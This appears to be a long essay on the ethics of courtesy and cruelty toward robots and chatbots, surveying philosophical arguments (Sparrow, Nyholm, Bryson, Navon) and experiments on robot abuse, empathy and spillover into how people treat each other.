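Sparrow can answer that cruelty consists in enjoying or wanting suffering, which requires no actual sufferer, while kindness consists partly in doing someone good. But this answer judges cruelty by the attitude behind it and kindness by its results. The two look much more alike if we judge both by attitude, and Sparrow himself grants that kindness to a robot is some evidence of a kind disposition. A weaker asymmetry remains, because patting a robot helps nobody and so earns little praise, even from people who take it as a sign of kindness.

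Coeckelbergh also compares kindness to robots with a pilot's training. A pilot acquires real skill in a simulator, and a person might practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later. This returns to the cultivation claim. However, simulators work because they respond to mistakes as a plane would. People tend to object when someone is unreasonable, so a chatbot that apologises instead gives its user very little practice in dealing with them.

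Sparrow regretted that he had not tested how many people share his intuitions. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the first experiment to do so. Observers judged how permissible various acts toward robots were and how virtuous the person doing them was. Their judgements did not confirm the asymmetry, and a symmetrical curve fitted them best. This does not refute Sparrow's reasoning about practical wisdom, which could be correct even if most people disagreed. But he wrote mainly for readers who already share the intuition, and there may be fewer of them than he supposed.

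### Four ways in which the human matters

Coeckelbergh has his own account of why robots might deserve some consideration. He calls it indirect moral standing, because it comes from the people who deal with the robot and from nothing inside the machine. He offers four grounds, each of which he considers sufficient:

- *People are social.* Others would regard someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to people.
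- *People have feelings.* Somebody has become attached to the robot, and others should respect that attachment.
- *People play and work together.* The robot has a part in a worthwhile game or project, which mistreating it would spoil.
- *People have doubts.* Somebody who deals with the robot seriously wonders whether it matters morally.

Attachment provides the most secure reason for civility. If a patient finds comfort in a care robot, a visitor who hits it hurts the patient. Nyholm and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that even Vincent Müller, who thinks that nobody can wrong a robot any more than a pencil or a toaster, accepts that a person might wrong the robot's owner. The reason based on play and work is similar, since a child loses a playmate if somebody breaks the robot. But neither reason applies to the novelist or the tormentor, because each is alone with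 a chatbot that nobody else uses or cares about.

Doubt is a strange item on the list because the doubter is unsure whether the robot matters for its own sake. Coeckelbergh counts it as indirect because it starts from a state of the human mind, but it is the precautionary argument again and no longer applies if machines are known to lack moral status.

The remaining ground is the opinion of other people. Coeckelbergh thinks that what counts as virtuous depends partly on how others see it, and that shared moral experience keeps this from being arbitrary. Most people would probably think badly of the tormentor if they knew, and they might think badly of the novelist too until she explained herself. People's reactions are good evidence about character when they know the facts, but it is hard to see how those reactions could *make* an act vicious. If everyone in a town found it ridiculous to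 thank a machine, their opinion would count against courtesy.

### Restraint as respect for human beings

The philosopher Sven Nyholm agrees that people owe nothing to today's robots, but he thinks people might owe it to humanity to treat some robots with restraint. He starts from Kant's formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. A robot that looks or acts human resembles something that deserves respect, so abusing it may express disrespect for humanity. According to a review of his book *Humans and Robots*, Nyholm holds that the formula "could" require some respect for such robots, but the reviewer reasonably asks whether it does.

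Someone who spits on a photograph of his sister expresses contempt for her, even though he does the paper no wrong and may never tell her. A chatbot may not be similar enough to the photograph for the same reasoning to apply, because a chatbot answering questions about a spreadsheet doesn't depict a particular person. It might be said to represent humanity in general, but the idea of insulting humanity in general is vague.

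The symbolic argument therefore works best when the machine plays a person. The tormentor's chatbot plays a wife. If he enjoys the husband's lines because of what they imply about wives, his contempt is for real people, much as the butler owner's is. The novelist types the same words to depict such contempt rather than express it, and readers do not generally accuse authors of sharing their villains' opinions.

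Nyholm has extended the argument from abuse to control. Wanting complete control over another person is wrong, so wanting it over a humanoid robot may symbolise something wrong, or at least be in poor taste. But giving up control could be dangerous, so he proposes not building humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and important benefit, as they might in therapy. Control over people is sometimes proper, however, as when a head teacher directs her staff or a parent holds a toddler's hand near a road. The argument can therefore condemn a robot's owner only if the owner's control resembles the domineering kind.

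### Can anyone be polite to a thing?

Sarah Buss argues in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) that people who treat one another politely directly acknowledge one another's dignity, as well as keeping social life running smoothly. Someone who keeps every promise to his neighbour but sneers whenever she speaks still fails to treat her with respect.

In *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), Cheshire Calhoun regards civility as a form of communication. Civil people display respect, tolerance or consideration through conventions that others can recognise. The display matters separately from the attitude, since a man may respect a colleague and still be uncivil by never showing it.

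Neither Buss nor Calhoun was writing about chatbots, but their accounts have fairly clear implications for them. Buss's account implies that a chatbot without moral status has no dignity to acknowledge. Calhoun's implies that thanking it tells no one that the user respects them, even though the software's "you're welcome" gives the exchange the form of politeness. If a child is listening, though, the child can at least hear what polite speech sounds like.

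Rudeness to a machine seems to fail in the same way. But contempt doesn't always need an audience. A man who writes in his diary that a colleague is vermin disrespects her even if she never reads it, because the entry is about her. When someone types "useless idiot" to a chatbot over a broken formula, there is no such person. On these theories, the tormentor therefore acts wrongly if his lines express contempt for women, but there is little reason to object to someone who swears at his software as he might at a printer.

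Amy Olberding's *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019) offers more support for courtesy. It draws on early Confucian philosophers, who thought of manners as part of ritual and valued ritual because it trains attention and feeling. One of them, Xunzi, defended sacrifices to the dead while holding that educated people perform them as a human practice, without believing they are serving spirits. So courtesy can make sense even to people who know that nobody receives it.

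The comparison with respect for the dead is limited, because a mourner honours someone who lived, whereas a chatbot was never a person. The idea that small courtesies train the person who performs them still applies, but this is the cultivation claim again. As a matter of manners alone, saying "please" to a chatbot is permissible and harmless, but mostly irrelevant.

### Practical wisdom against treating chatbots as people

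Miyahara and Shimizu reverse the expression claim, arguing that treating chatbots like people can itself show a defect of character. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Lemoine wanted Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it and to consider its stated wishes about its well-being.

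Their argument uses Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between too much and too little of something. A person who stays pleasant while a friend makes a bigoted remark is too friendly, and compassion can also go too far. A good manager listens with compassion when an employee asks for better conditions. If she responds the same way to a chatbot because it generated the same sentence, she has missed a difference that a wise person would notice.

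Noticing it takes two skills. The first is to step back from what one seems to perceive. People usually see that a friend is delighted without working it out, and for most of history it was safe to trust this kind of perception, because very few objects looked as if they had minds. Chatbots have changed that. The second is to keep the earlier part of the conversation in view. Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and only then did LaMDA produce the statement that it wanted everyone to understand it was a person. The writer Janelle Shane made the point by asking GPT-3, another language model, what it was like to be a squirrel. The output described being a squirrel as very exciting and involving a lot of food.

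If chatbots have no moral status, this is a convincing argument against doing what they ask for their own sake, but it has much less bearing on manners. Miyahara and Shimizu mention abusive language as one way people might mistreat a chatbot, but they set it aside to focus on sincere engagement with a chatbot's requests. Their conclusion that the argument from character fails to support moral treatment of chatbots is therefore broader than their argument supports. A user who types "please" isn't granting a request or showing compassion, and need not be confused about anything.

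The same wisdom would count against abuse. Someone who remembers that there is nobody on the other side has nobody to be angry with. The man who called his chatbot a useless idiot had momentarily forgotten this. The tormentor's enjoyment seems to require him to treat the begging as real while he savours it. The novelist does have the discernment that Miyahara and Shimizu recommend, because she knows that the prompts she writes affect the wife's replies, and she rewrites them until the replies are useful.

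### Bryson's case for tools

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). In her view, people should not describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for anything, because people own robots and decide their goals and behaviour. She argues that humanising robots further dehumanises real people and leads to misallocated resources and responsibility.

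In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Navon (2021) recounts how she came to the title. She was shocked that people were repelled by the idea of switching off a humanoid robot. She tried to persuade them that a mindless machine was not a moral patient, and when that failed, she used the word "slave" to stress that they could turn it off. She later called the title a mistake because she had assumed every reader would take for granted that nobody can own a person.

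Bryson's position is partly about design. Nyholm and colleagues report that she warns against building any robot to which people would have obligations, and wants robots to be tools that benefit humans. Designers would then have no reason to make a robot that begs, so the tormentor would lose the opportunity to torment it. The position would need to make some allowance for the novelist, who needs a program that can imitate a humiliated wife. It does not require rudeness. A carpenter can talk kindly to her saw without being mistaken about what it is, and Bryson would be concerned only if the carpenter spent money on the saw's welfare or blamed it for a bad cut.

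Responsibility is the more serious worry. Nyholm and colleagues describe a care robot that gives an old woman bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill as a result. When her family complains, the company points to small print saying that customers use the robot at their own risk. The more people think of the robot as a companion who made a mistake, the easier it may be for the company to avoid blame.

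Giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility in a similar way. But this does not count against good manners, since a patient who thanks a medical chatbot can still sue the firm that sold it.

### Whether courtesy misleads the courteous

Someone might accept all this and still worry that courtesy could lead to the errors that Bryson fears. A user who thanks an AI system every day may begin to feel that there is someone to thank, then start confiding in the system, and then come to prefer it to people because it is easier to deal with.

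Philosophers disagree about how bad such an illusion would be. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that people have a duty to see the world as it is, so it is wrong to let oneself be deceived about a robot. Nyholm and colleagues set out several replies. Children grow up with cuddly toys and imaginary characters, and nobody calls this deception. Baby dolls can help people with dementia recall a rewarding time in their lives, although they are also the people least able to tell that the doll isn't a real baby. John Danaher thinks it matters more if a robot hides an ability it has, such as recording, than if it appears to have feelings it lacks.

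All of these arguments concern what a machine's appearance leads people to believe. The objection to courtesy also depends on the claim that users' own polite words help produce that belief, and none of these philosophers offers evidence for it. The experiments on social responses to computers suggest that people can be polite to a machine while denying that it warrants politeness. The chatbot's own words seem a more likely source of confusion, because "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible about this" does more to suggest a mind than a user's "please" does.

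Even if courtesy did mislead people, that would not justify insults. A person can refrain from insulting a chatbot without expressing any belief about what it is. Insults also presuppose a mind at least as much as thanks do, since only something with a mind can be an idiot in the ordinary sense. Someone who wanted to treat the chatbot purely as a tool would type "Fix column C", with neither thanks nor insults.

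### The virtuous servant owner

Navon wants to keep both the defence of good character and the warning against illusion. He discusses "mindless humanoids", robots that behave like people but lack consciousness, and takes his model from Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, whose legal code allows a master to work a heathen slave relentlessly. Maimonides adds that virtue and wisdom require the master to share every dish with the slave, feed him first, speak to him calmly, listen to his complaints, and not shame him by hand or by word.

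Navon calls human slavery anathema to modern moral thought, but he wants people to treat robots the way Maimonides told masters to treat slaves. Rules about food are irrelevant to robots, but he keeps the rules against violence, shouting and verbal humiliation, and he counts "please" and "thank you" as part of speaking calmly. Some of Maimonides' reasons, such as the duty to imitate God's mercy, concern only the master, so Navon thinks they hold regardless of the servant's moral status.

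Navon wants owners to think of the robot as a servant *because* the idea is uncomfortable. If they started to believe that they had a real relationship with it, they would have to conclude that they were slaveholders. Since they could not bear that, they would give up the belief. He would also forbid using robots as companions.

A single word may not be enough to achieve this. An owner who feels uneasy about having a slave might decide that the robot deserves its freedom, which is the belief Navon hopes to prevent. Another owner might find that he likes being a master. Navon quotes Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, on a kind-hearted mistress whom slaveholding hardened. Navon argues that the customs of the time required her to treat Douglass as less than human, whereas a machine programmed to obey never has to be subdued. That may be so, but Cappuccio and colleagues worried about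 voice assistants because commanding them takes no effort. As a safeguard, Navon would have the robot object calmly to abuse and refuse to comply, which a cowering slave could not do.

Navon also considers two other ways to stay kind without being fooled. Jordan Wales suggests that people redirect the empathy they feel for a robot toward the unknown people whose interactions shaped its personality. This fits language models rather well, because their training text came from human writers. Navon finds Wales's suggestion impractical, like thinking of the baker with every bite of a cookie. Raffaele Rodogno suggests that people could respond to robots as they do to fiction, feeling sad for Anna Karenina without believing that she exists. Navon objects that robots are physically present and people interact with them day after day, so the sense of fiction won't last.

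Of the views considered here, Navon's is the only one that clearly calls for saying "please". Under it, both the tormentor and the man with the spreadsheet would be at fault. It fits the novelist's case poorly, because a rule against verbal humiliation applies to her words regardless of why she typed them. Rodogno's suggestion suits her much better, since she already treats the conversation as fiction and will close it when the chapter is finished.

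## Laboratory experiments in which people mistreat robots

Philosophers who argue from imagined cases, such as a man smashing a lifelike robot dog, have to guess how real people would feel and act. Experimenters have tried to find out by asking volunteers to shock, hammer and shake robots, or by showing them films of other people doing so. If the argument modelled on Kant is right, some machines should trigger the responses people have to a suffering person or animal, and repeated mistreatment should then weaken those responses.

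### Electric shocks and a hammer

The first experiment in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) was adapted from one by the psychologist Stanley Milgram. Milgram's experimenter told volunteers to give a learner a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but eventually begged them to stop. Bartneck and Hu replaced him with a robot that could make facial expressions, shake its arms and speak in a synthetic voice. Twenty students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven taught it word combinations and raised the shock by 15 volts after each error. As the voltage rose, the robot shook harder and said things such as "Please, please stop." If a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

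All of Bartneck and Hu's participants in Eindhoven gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that they copied, only 40% of participants reached the maximum, and the average final shock was 315 volts. The Eindhoven participants showed some compassion for the robot, but they always continued when urged. Bartneck and Hu concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing people. That is very likely true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because they ran no human-learner group of their own and compared their results with those of volunteers Milgram had tested decades earlier. Because everyone reached the maximum, the voltages also don't show which participants hated giving the shocks and which didn't mind.

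Bartneck and Hu also cite an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues that used a virtual character as the learner. Of the 23 people who could see the character, 17 gave the highest shock, compared with all of those who could not. The sample was small, but the results suggest that visible distress restrains some people.

In their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu used small crawling robots that move toward light. Each of 25 design students guided one with a flashlight for three minutes while a computer supposedly assessed it. Some students had a "smart" robot that found the light easily, while others had a "stupid" one that veered to one side because the researchers had turned down one of its two light sensors. The computer always reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass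 on its genes.

Students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one. If intelligence made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time, so the result is only just statistically significant. Bartneck and Hu decided during the experiment to analyse men and women separately, which left them with groups of five to nine people. The robots' intelligence had no clear effect on how many pieces they broke into. A camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the sessions, so the researchers could not measure how long people hesitated.

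The number of hammer blows is hard to interpret. A single heavy blow could come from indifference or from a wish to get it over with, and a series of taps could come from reluctance or from inexperience with hammers. Students may also have been gentler with the smart robot because it looked more expensive. Bartneck and Hu call their results more an indication than a solid proof. The students' reactions are at least as informative as the counts. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and almost all of those on the usable recordings giggled or laughed at the end, as some of Milgram's volunteers had.

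### Hesitating to hit Frank

Kate Darling, who had proposed legal protection for social robots, first explored the question informally. According to YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), participants named some robots, played with them and were then reluctant when she asked them to torture and kill the machines. She could draw no firm conclusion without a controlled comparison, so she later ran one.

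In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to observe a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, and then strike it with a mallet. The toy moved around for about half of them and lay still for the rest. Some participants also read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Others read about a nameless object that had been around the lab for months and had behaved oddly since it got out of the building. A third group read nothing. The researchers timed how long each person waited before striking, and counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest wait.

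People waited 5.4 seconds on average after reading about Frank, 6.1 seconds after reading about the nameless object and 3.5 seconds with no story. The two stories did not differ significantly in their effect. Almost all of the effect came from the motionless toys, where people waited 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without. For moving toys the averages were 5.1 seconds with a story and 4.4 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, movement did not make people hesitate more. They suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple scuttling fell short of what the story had led people to expect. The apparent link between movement and the effect of a story comes from a later, unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

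A story could delay the blow without causing pity, because being told to hit the subject of a cheerful biography is odd, and people may take longer to obey an odd instruction. The best evidence for pity comes from a questionnaire on empathic concern, which is a tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored in the upper half waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the lower half. Among participants who faced a motionless toy, higher scores were associated with longer waits only for those who had read a story. One participant reported feeling sympathy because he or she had also been at the lab for a few months.

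On the radio programme Science Friday, Darling called this "just a little experiment" and said it may indicate a link between how empathic people are and how they treat a robot that they know is a machine. That reading is fair, and it supports the part of Kant's lectures in which he treats cruelty as a sign of character. But the link is between group averages that differ by a few seconds, so timing one person would be a poor way to judge their empathy.

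### Watching a robot suffer

Other researchers have used films to avoid destroying robots. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed people two videos of Pleo, a toy dinosaur, in which a person either treated it kindly or tortured it. Viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video, felt worse afterwards and expressed concern for the robot. Some had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but this made no difference to their reactions.

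Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* that there were 40 viewers, and that the abused robot cried and choked while the well-treated one purred and babbled. Crying is unpleasant to hear even from a toy, so the viewers may have been reacting partly to the noise itself.

A follow-up study, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI*, used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity. Its 14 participants watched someone treat a human, a robot or an inanimate object either affectionately or violently. Their brain activity did not differ between the human and the robot when the treatment was affectionate. When it was violent, both the scans and the participants' reports indicated more distress and concern for the human than for the robot.

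A later review, *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, emphasises instead that this study found similar activity for humans and robots in several brain regions. Both descriptions can be right, since a region may respond to humans and robots but more strongly to humans. With 14 participants, though, the study would miss all but large differences, so its failure to find one in a region is weak evidence that none exists.

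Later studies used still pictures. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, or harmless ones. The later part of one brain wave was larger for painful pictures of both human and robot hands. The earlier part was larger only for painful pictures of human hands, although the test of whether responses to human and robot hands differed fell just short of statistical significance. Suzuki and colleagues infer that empathy for robots starts more weakly than empathy for humans.

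*Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured blood flow in the front of the brain while 39 adults looked at human and robot faces, some pierced by a needle. Responses to human and robot pain did not differ significantly, even though participants rated the two differently. The blood-flow measure may have missed a difference that participants could report, so this result is poor evidence that people respond to robots as they do to humans.

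A preliminary survey by Chin and colleagues illustrates another problem. They asked 63 people to describe in single words what each person or robot in a photograph was feeling. With a needle in the face, "pain" was the most common answer for both, given 179 times for robots and 167 for humans. But the question assumed that the robot was feeling something, and people asked to find a feeling in a robot's face evidently will. When a cotton swab touched a robot's face, which the researchers had intended as a pleasant touch, the most common answer was "fear".

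### A robot that whimpers when shaken

Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University, asked participants to shake a robot violently. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the robot sometimes did nothing and at other times made a pitiful crying sound or widened its "eyes" to look sad. People were more likely to feel guilty when it reacted. International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds* reports that participants given a choice were more likely to take on a boring task than to shake a robot that made pitiful noises.

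The choice is better evidence than a questionnaire because participants gave up something to avoid shaking the robot. But they gave up only a few minutes, and they may have been avoiding an annoying sound. A comparison with a robot that made an equally grating mechanical screech would help test this. If people readily shook the screeching robot but spared the whimpering one, that would be strong evidence that they were responding to apparent pain.

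In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, Wieringa warns that companies could exploit people's compassion for robots once they find a way to profit from it. A person who pities a whimpering robot may treat it more gently, but may also keep paying for it. This risk is another reason for the design rule that robots should look as non-sentient as possible.

### The same violence toward a man and a robot

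Pity for a robot is hard to interpret without knowing how people react to the same treatment of a human, and no ethics board would allow that treatment in a laboratory. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, used existing video instead. In 2019 the company Corridor Digital released a video in which people torment a humanoid robot as it tries to carry boxes. The robot was an animation that copied a human actor's movements. The company also shared the footage of the actor, so the researchers had almost identical films of the abuse of a man and of a robot.

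Online participants watched 14 clips in which either a man or a robot was mistreated, with acts ranging from insults to gunfire. They rated each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The average rating was 2.40 for the man and 2.53 for the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant, and Bartneck and Keijsers concluded that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human.

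That conclusion goes too far, because each participant saw only one victim. The ratings were close, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 0.4 of a point. But one traveller may give a hotel four stars and another give a campsite four stars without either believing that the two are equally comfortable. Participants who rated the man and the robot side by side might well have given them different ratings.

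Bartneck and Keijsers excluded 39 of their 166 participants for finding the clips unrealistic or having seen them before. Those people were less inclined than the rest to anthropomorphise, so they may have been the most likely to answer that it was only a robot. With everyone included, the averages were 2.41 for the man and 2.61 for the robot, and the difference came closer to significance. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions may have introduced a bias, but they thought that keeping people who did not believe what they saw would have introduced a larger one. They also note that they had not told participants whether the robot could feel pain. Some participants may have condemned the abuse because they thought it hurt the robot.

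Two more clips showed the victim fighting back. Participants found this more acceptable from the man (3.74) than from the robot (2.99). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this with an earlier study of children and a robot called Robovie. In that study, slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it.

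Bartneck and Keijsers also take the result as evidence that participants condemned the abuse because the robot seemed human, rather than because they thought bullying was wrong whoever the victim was. They reason that people who objected to violence as such would have judged both counterattacks alike. This does not follow, because someone could think that bullying always reflects badly on the bully, as Sparrow does, and also think that a machine that attacks people is dangerous.

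### Human likeness and anger at the abuser

More recently, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which robots people want to protect. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, they showed 201 online participants one of three real videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, they hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid made by the company Unitree. Average reported anger was higher for the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than for the spider-like robot (3.04). Software that read participants' expressions through a webcam detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot, which participants also rated the eeriest.

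The videos differ in too many ways to show that human likeness caused the anger. Only the humanoid was taunted, and only the spider lost its legs. A robot that keeps getting up after a kick might provoke sympathy whatever its shape. Participants also rated the two-legged robot and the humanoid about equally human. The paper describes the Unitree machine as fully humanoid in one place and as four-legged and animal-like in another.

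The written answers are more useful. People who saw the spider often treated the abuse as a property issue, though one admitted to feeling "irrationally" bad for it. People who saw the other two robots wrote more about the abusers. Some called the abuse a moral failing, and others predicted that anyone who treated a robot this way would treat people badly too. These predictions show how widely ordinary people share Kant's worry, but they had no more evidence for it than he did.

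*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers the same three kinds of robot, again with 201 participants, and finds that people's moral outlook affected how they reasoned. Those who scored low on a measure of progressivism tended to judge the abuser's character, while those who scored high thought more about the future. Philosophers make a similar distinction between abuse as the expression of a vice and abuse as a cause of later harm, so the two arguments may appeal to different audiences.

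The 2025 paper recommends humanlike features for robots that are likely to be abused, such as those in schools and public places. Flattery's rule implies the opposite. The recommendations differ because Yang and colleagues want to protect the robot, while Flattery wants to protect the people who might become hardened by abusing it. A humanlike face may stop most teenagers from kicking a delivery robot but give those who still kick it more practice in ignoring a face. To know which design is better for people, we would need to know how many the face deters and how much the practice harms the rest.

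### Bystanders who copy and bystanders who help

Abuse can also affect the people who see it. Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University in South Korea showed volunteers short videos of customers mistreating service robots. *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, describes two responses. Viewers could come to see rudeness as more normal, which made them more willing to copy it, or they could feel sorry for the robot, which made them more willing to help. They were more likely to feel sympathy if the robot had a humanlike design or if being a moral person was central to how they saw themselves.

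*How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?* (2025) reports on more than 500 participants and links the copying of mistreatment to social learning theory, which holds that people learn rules by watching what happens to others. If a customer insults a robot and nobody objects, onlookers may conclude that the rules allow it. This is a plausible prediction from the theory. To test it directly, researchers could show some viewers an abuser who gets away with it and others an abuser whom the staff rebuke.

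Gong measured what people said they were willing to do after watching a video, which often differs from what they do in a hotel. His suggestion that customers may go on to mistreat human staff is speculation. Still, if people do copy the mistreatment they see, that gives anyone a reason for restraint that does not depend on how mistreating robots affects their own character. Someone who could insult robots without becoming less kind might still teach onlookers to do it. This reason applies only when other people are present.

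### Reluctant abusers and single visits

In the experiments with shocks, hammers, mallets and shaking, somebody in authority asked participants to mistreat the robot. Bartneck came to see this as a serious problem, and in their 2020 paper he and Keijsers concede that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than robot abuse. The arguments from character are mostly about people who mistreat machines because they enjoy it, such as a man who torments a companion chatbot. A student who giggles nervously while following instructions is not much like him. Laboratory experiments rarely capture behavior like his, because people tend to behave well when they know a researcher is watching.

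The presence of a researcher can also make people seem colder than they are. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that a participant may leave out "please" when speaking to a robot because they want to look rational. So a laboratory can lead some participants to act more politely, and others more indifferently, than they would at home.

Novelty is a further difficulty, since many participants had probably never handled such a robot before. Heyselaar failed to replicate the classic politeness experiment with desktop computers, which raised the possibility that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Spending ten minutes with Pleo did not change how people felt about its torture, but owning it for a year might make them bored with it or fonder of it.

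Even a study that lasted months could be ambiguous. If volunteers struck a Hexbug every week and hesitated less each time, they might be growing callous or learning that the toy does not get hurt. To find out which, researchers would need to see how the same volunteers reacted to a person in distress. Bartneck and Hu asked their students afterwards whether the experiment had upset them, and none reported serious concerns. Darling and colleagues finished with a questionnaire. Neither team checked how participants treated other people after the experiment.

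### Does hesitation support Kant's argument?

Darling's mallet experiment, Wieringa's boring task and the films of Pleo all support the first premise, that some machines trigger reactions like those that people and animals trigger, at least for robots that have a story or seem to be in pain. People who hesitate to hit a toy are probably anthropomorphising it, but this is consistent with the premise, which is only about how they react. The reactions are weak, however. In Eindhoven, three requests from an experimenter were enough to overcome them every time.

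The second premise, that mistreating machines hardens people toward humans, assumes that people react to both from the same disposition. Darling's finding on empathic concern gives this some support, since people who reported more compassion for others took longer to hit the toy. But an experiment that measures each person once cannot show whether mistreating machines weakens that disposition. People might get used to mistreating robots without becoming harder toward humans, as a surgeon can get used to cutting without becoming callous.

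The results are also hard to apply to chatbots, because nearly all of this mistreatment was physical. Three of the 14 clips that Bartneck and Keijsers used contained only verbal abuse, such as "You are completely useless!" They found no sign that having a robot rather than a man as the target changed participants' judgments more or less in these clips than in the others. But the robot was human-shaped and stood in front of the person shouting at it. Bartneck and Keijsers also cite an experiment in which people punished a physically present robot less severely than its virtual replica, which suggests that people would show less restraint toward a chatbot.

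Researchers could test this with the set-up of *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), in which an actor posing as a participant insulted either a robot or a computer that was recording a group's answers. Adding a text chatbot that apologised would bring the experiment close to the case of the man with the spreadsheet. An apology may not affect people the way a whimper does, since users in the chat logs that Zeng and colleagues studied were more often hostile after an apology than after other replies.

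## Experiments on whether dealing with machines changes how people treat each other

Experiments on robot abuse usually end when participants leave the laboratory, so they cannot show whether mistreating machines makes people treat one another worse. In an ideal experiment, researchers would recruit several hundred people who use a chatbot at work and randomly assign each of them to one of three ways of talking to it for a month. One group would insult the chatbot whenever it made a mistake, another would give terse commands without insults, and a third would add "please" and "thank you". Some days after the month ended, each participant would deal with a person who made a similar mistake, without knowing that this was part of the study. Comparing the other two groups with the terse group would show whether insulting a chatbot makes people treat others worse and whether being courteous to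 it makes them treat others better.

None of the experiments described below assigned people to be civil or abusive to an AI and then measured how they treated a person. If anyone has published such a study, it is hard to find. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that an ethics board may not approve an experiment that requires participants to abuse a robot. Telling participants to be abusive would also weaken the test, because someone who types insults at a researcher's request may only be following instructions. Measuring aggression toward people is easier. Bartneck and Keijsers note that researchers can look for small breaches of manners that hurt slightly but do no real harm.

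Researchers have instead varied what people believe about their partner, how the partner behaves, or how humanlike a machine seems.

### Harsher ratings after working with an AI

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,261 people. Each participant spent two and a half minutes with a partner thinking up a funny caption for a photo, and the ten best captions had a chance of winning $25. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. In both cases the partner was the language model GPT-4, prompted slightly differently to make "Alex" write like a person. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", which another participant, Taylor, had supposedly written.

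People who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when they expected only the researchers to see it. These effects are small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would give the lower rating about 57% of the time.

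Participants might have rated Taylor lower because the AI's captions had been funnier than Alex's. Tey and colleagues checked this by asking 946 other people to rate captions from both groups, and the ratings did not differ. Participants who had worked with the AI were also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

Tey and colleagues favor the explanation that a demanding attitude carried over from the AI to Taylor. They used GPT-4 to score the conversations, and human coders found the same pattern. Participants were more demanding toward the supposed AI than toward Alex, showed it less warmth, and treated it more as a means to an end. But the two groups did not differ significantly in politeness, and those who dealt with the supposed AI still marked Taylor down. This weakens the case for citing the study as a reason to say "please" to chatbots.

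The experiments compared talking to an AI with talking to a supposed human, so they cannot show the effects of rudeness. They also lacked a group that rated Taylor's caption without having worked with anyone. A few minutes of joking with a stranger could put people in a generous mood, in which case Alex made participants kinder and the AI had no effect on them. Participants rated the caption immediately after the chat, and Tey and colleagues say that later studies should test how long the effect lasts. They suggest that a cooling-off period might help before someone judges another person's work.

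### Cooperation after playing with a bot

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 American adults play ten rounds with a computer program and then ten with a real person. They told some participants that the program was a bot and others that it was a human. The program followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or copy the other player's last move (tit for tat).

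Participants who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the person. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in the first study and 26% lower in the second. For example, someone who would otherwise have cooperated 60% of the time would do so about 42% of the time based on the first estimate and 53% based on the second.

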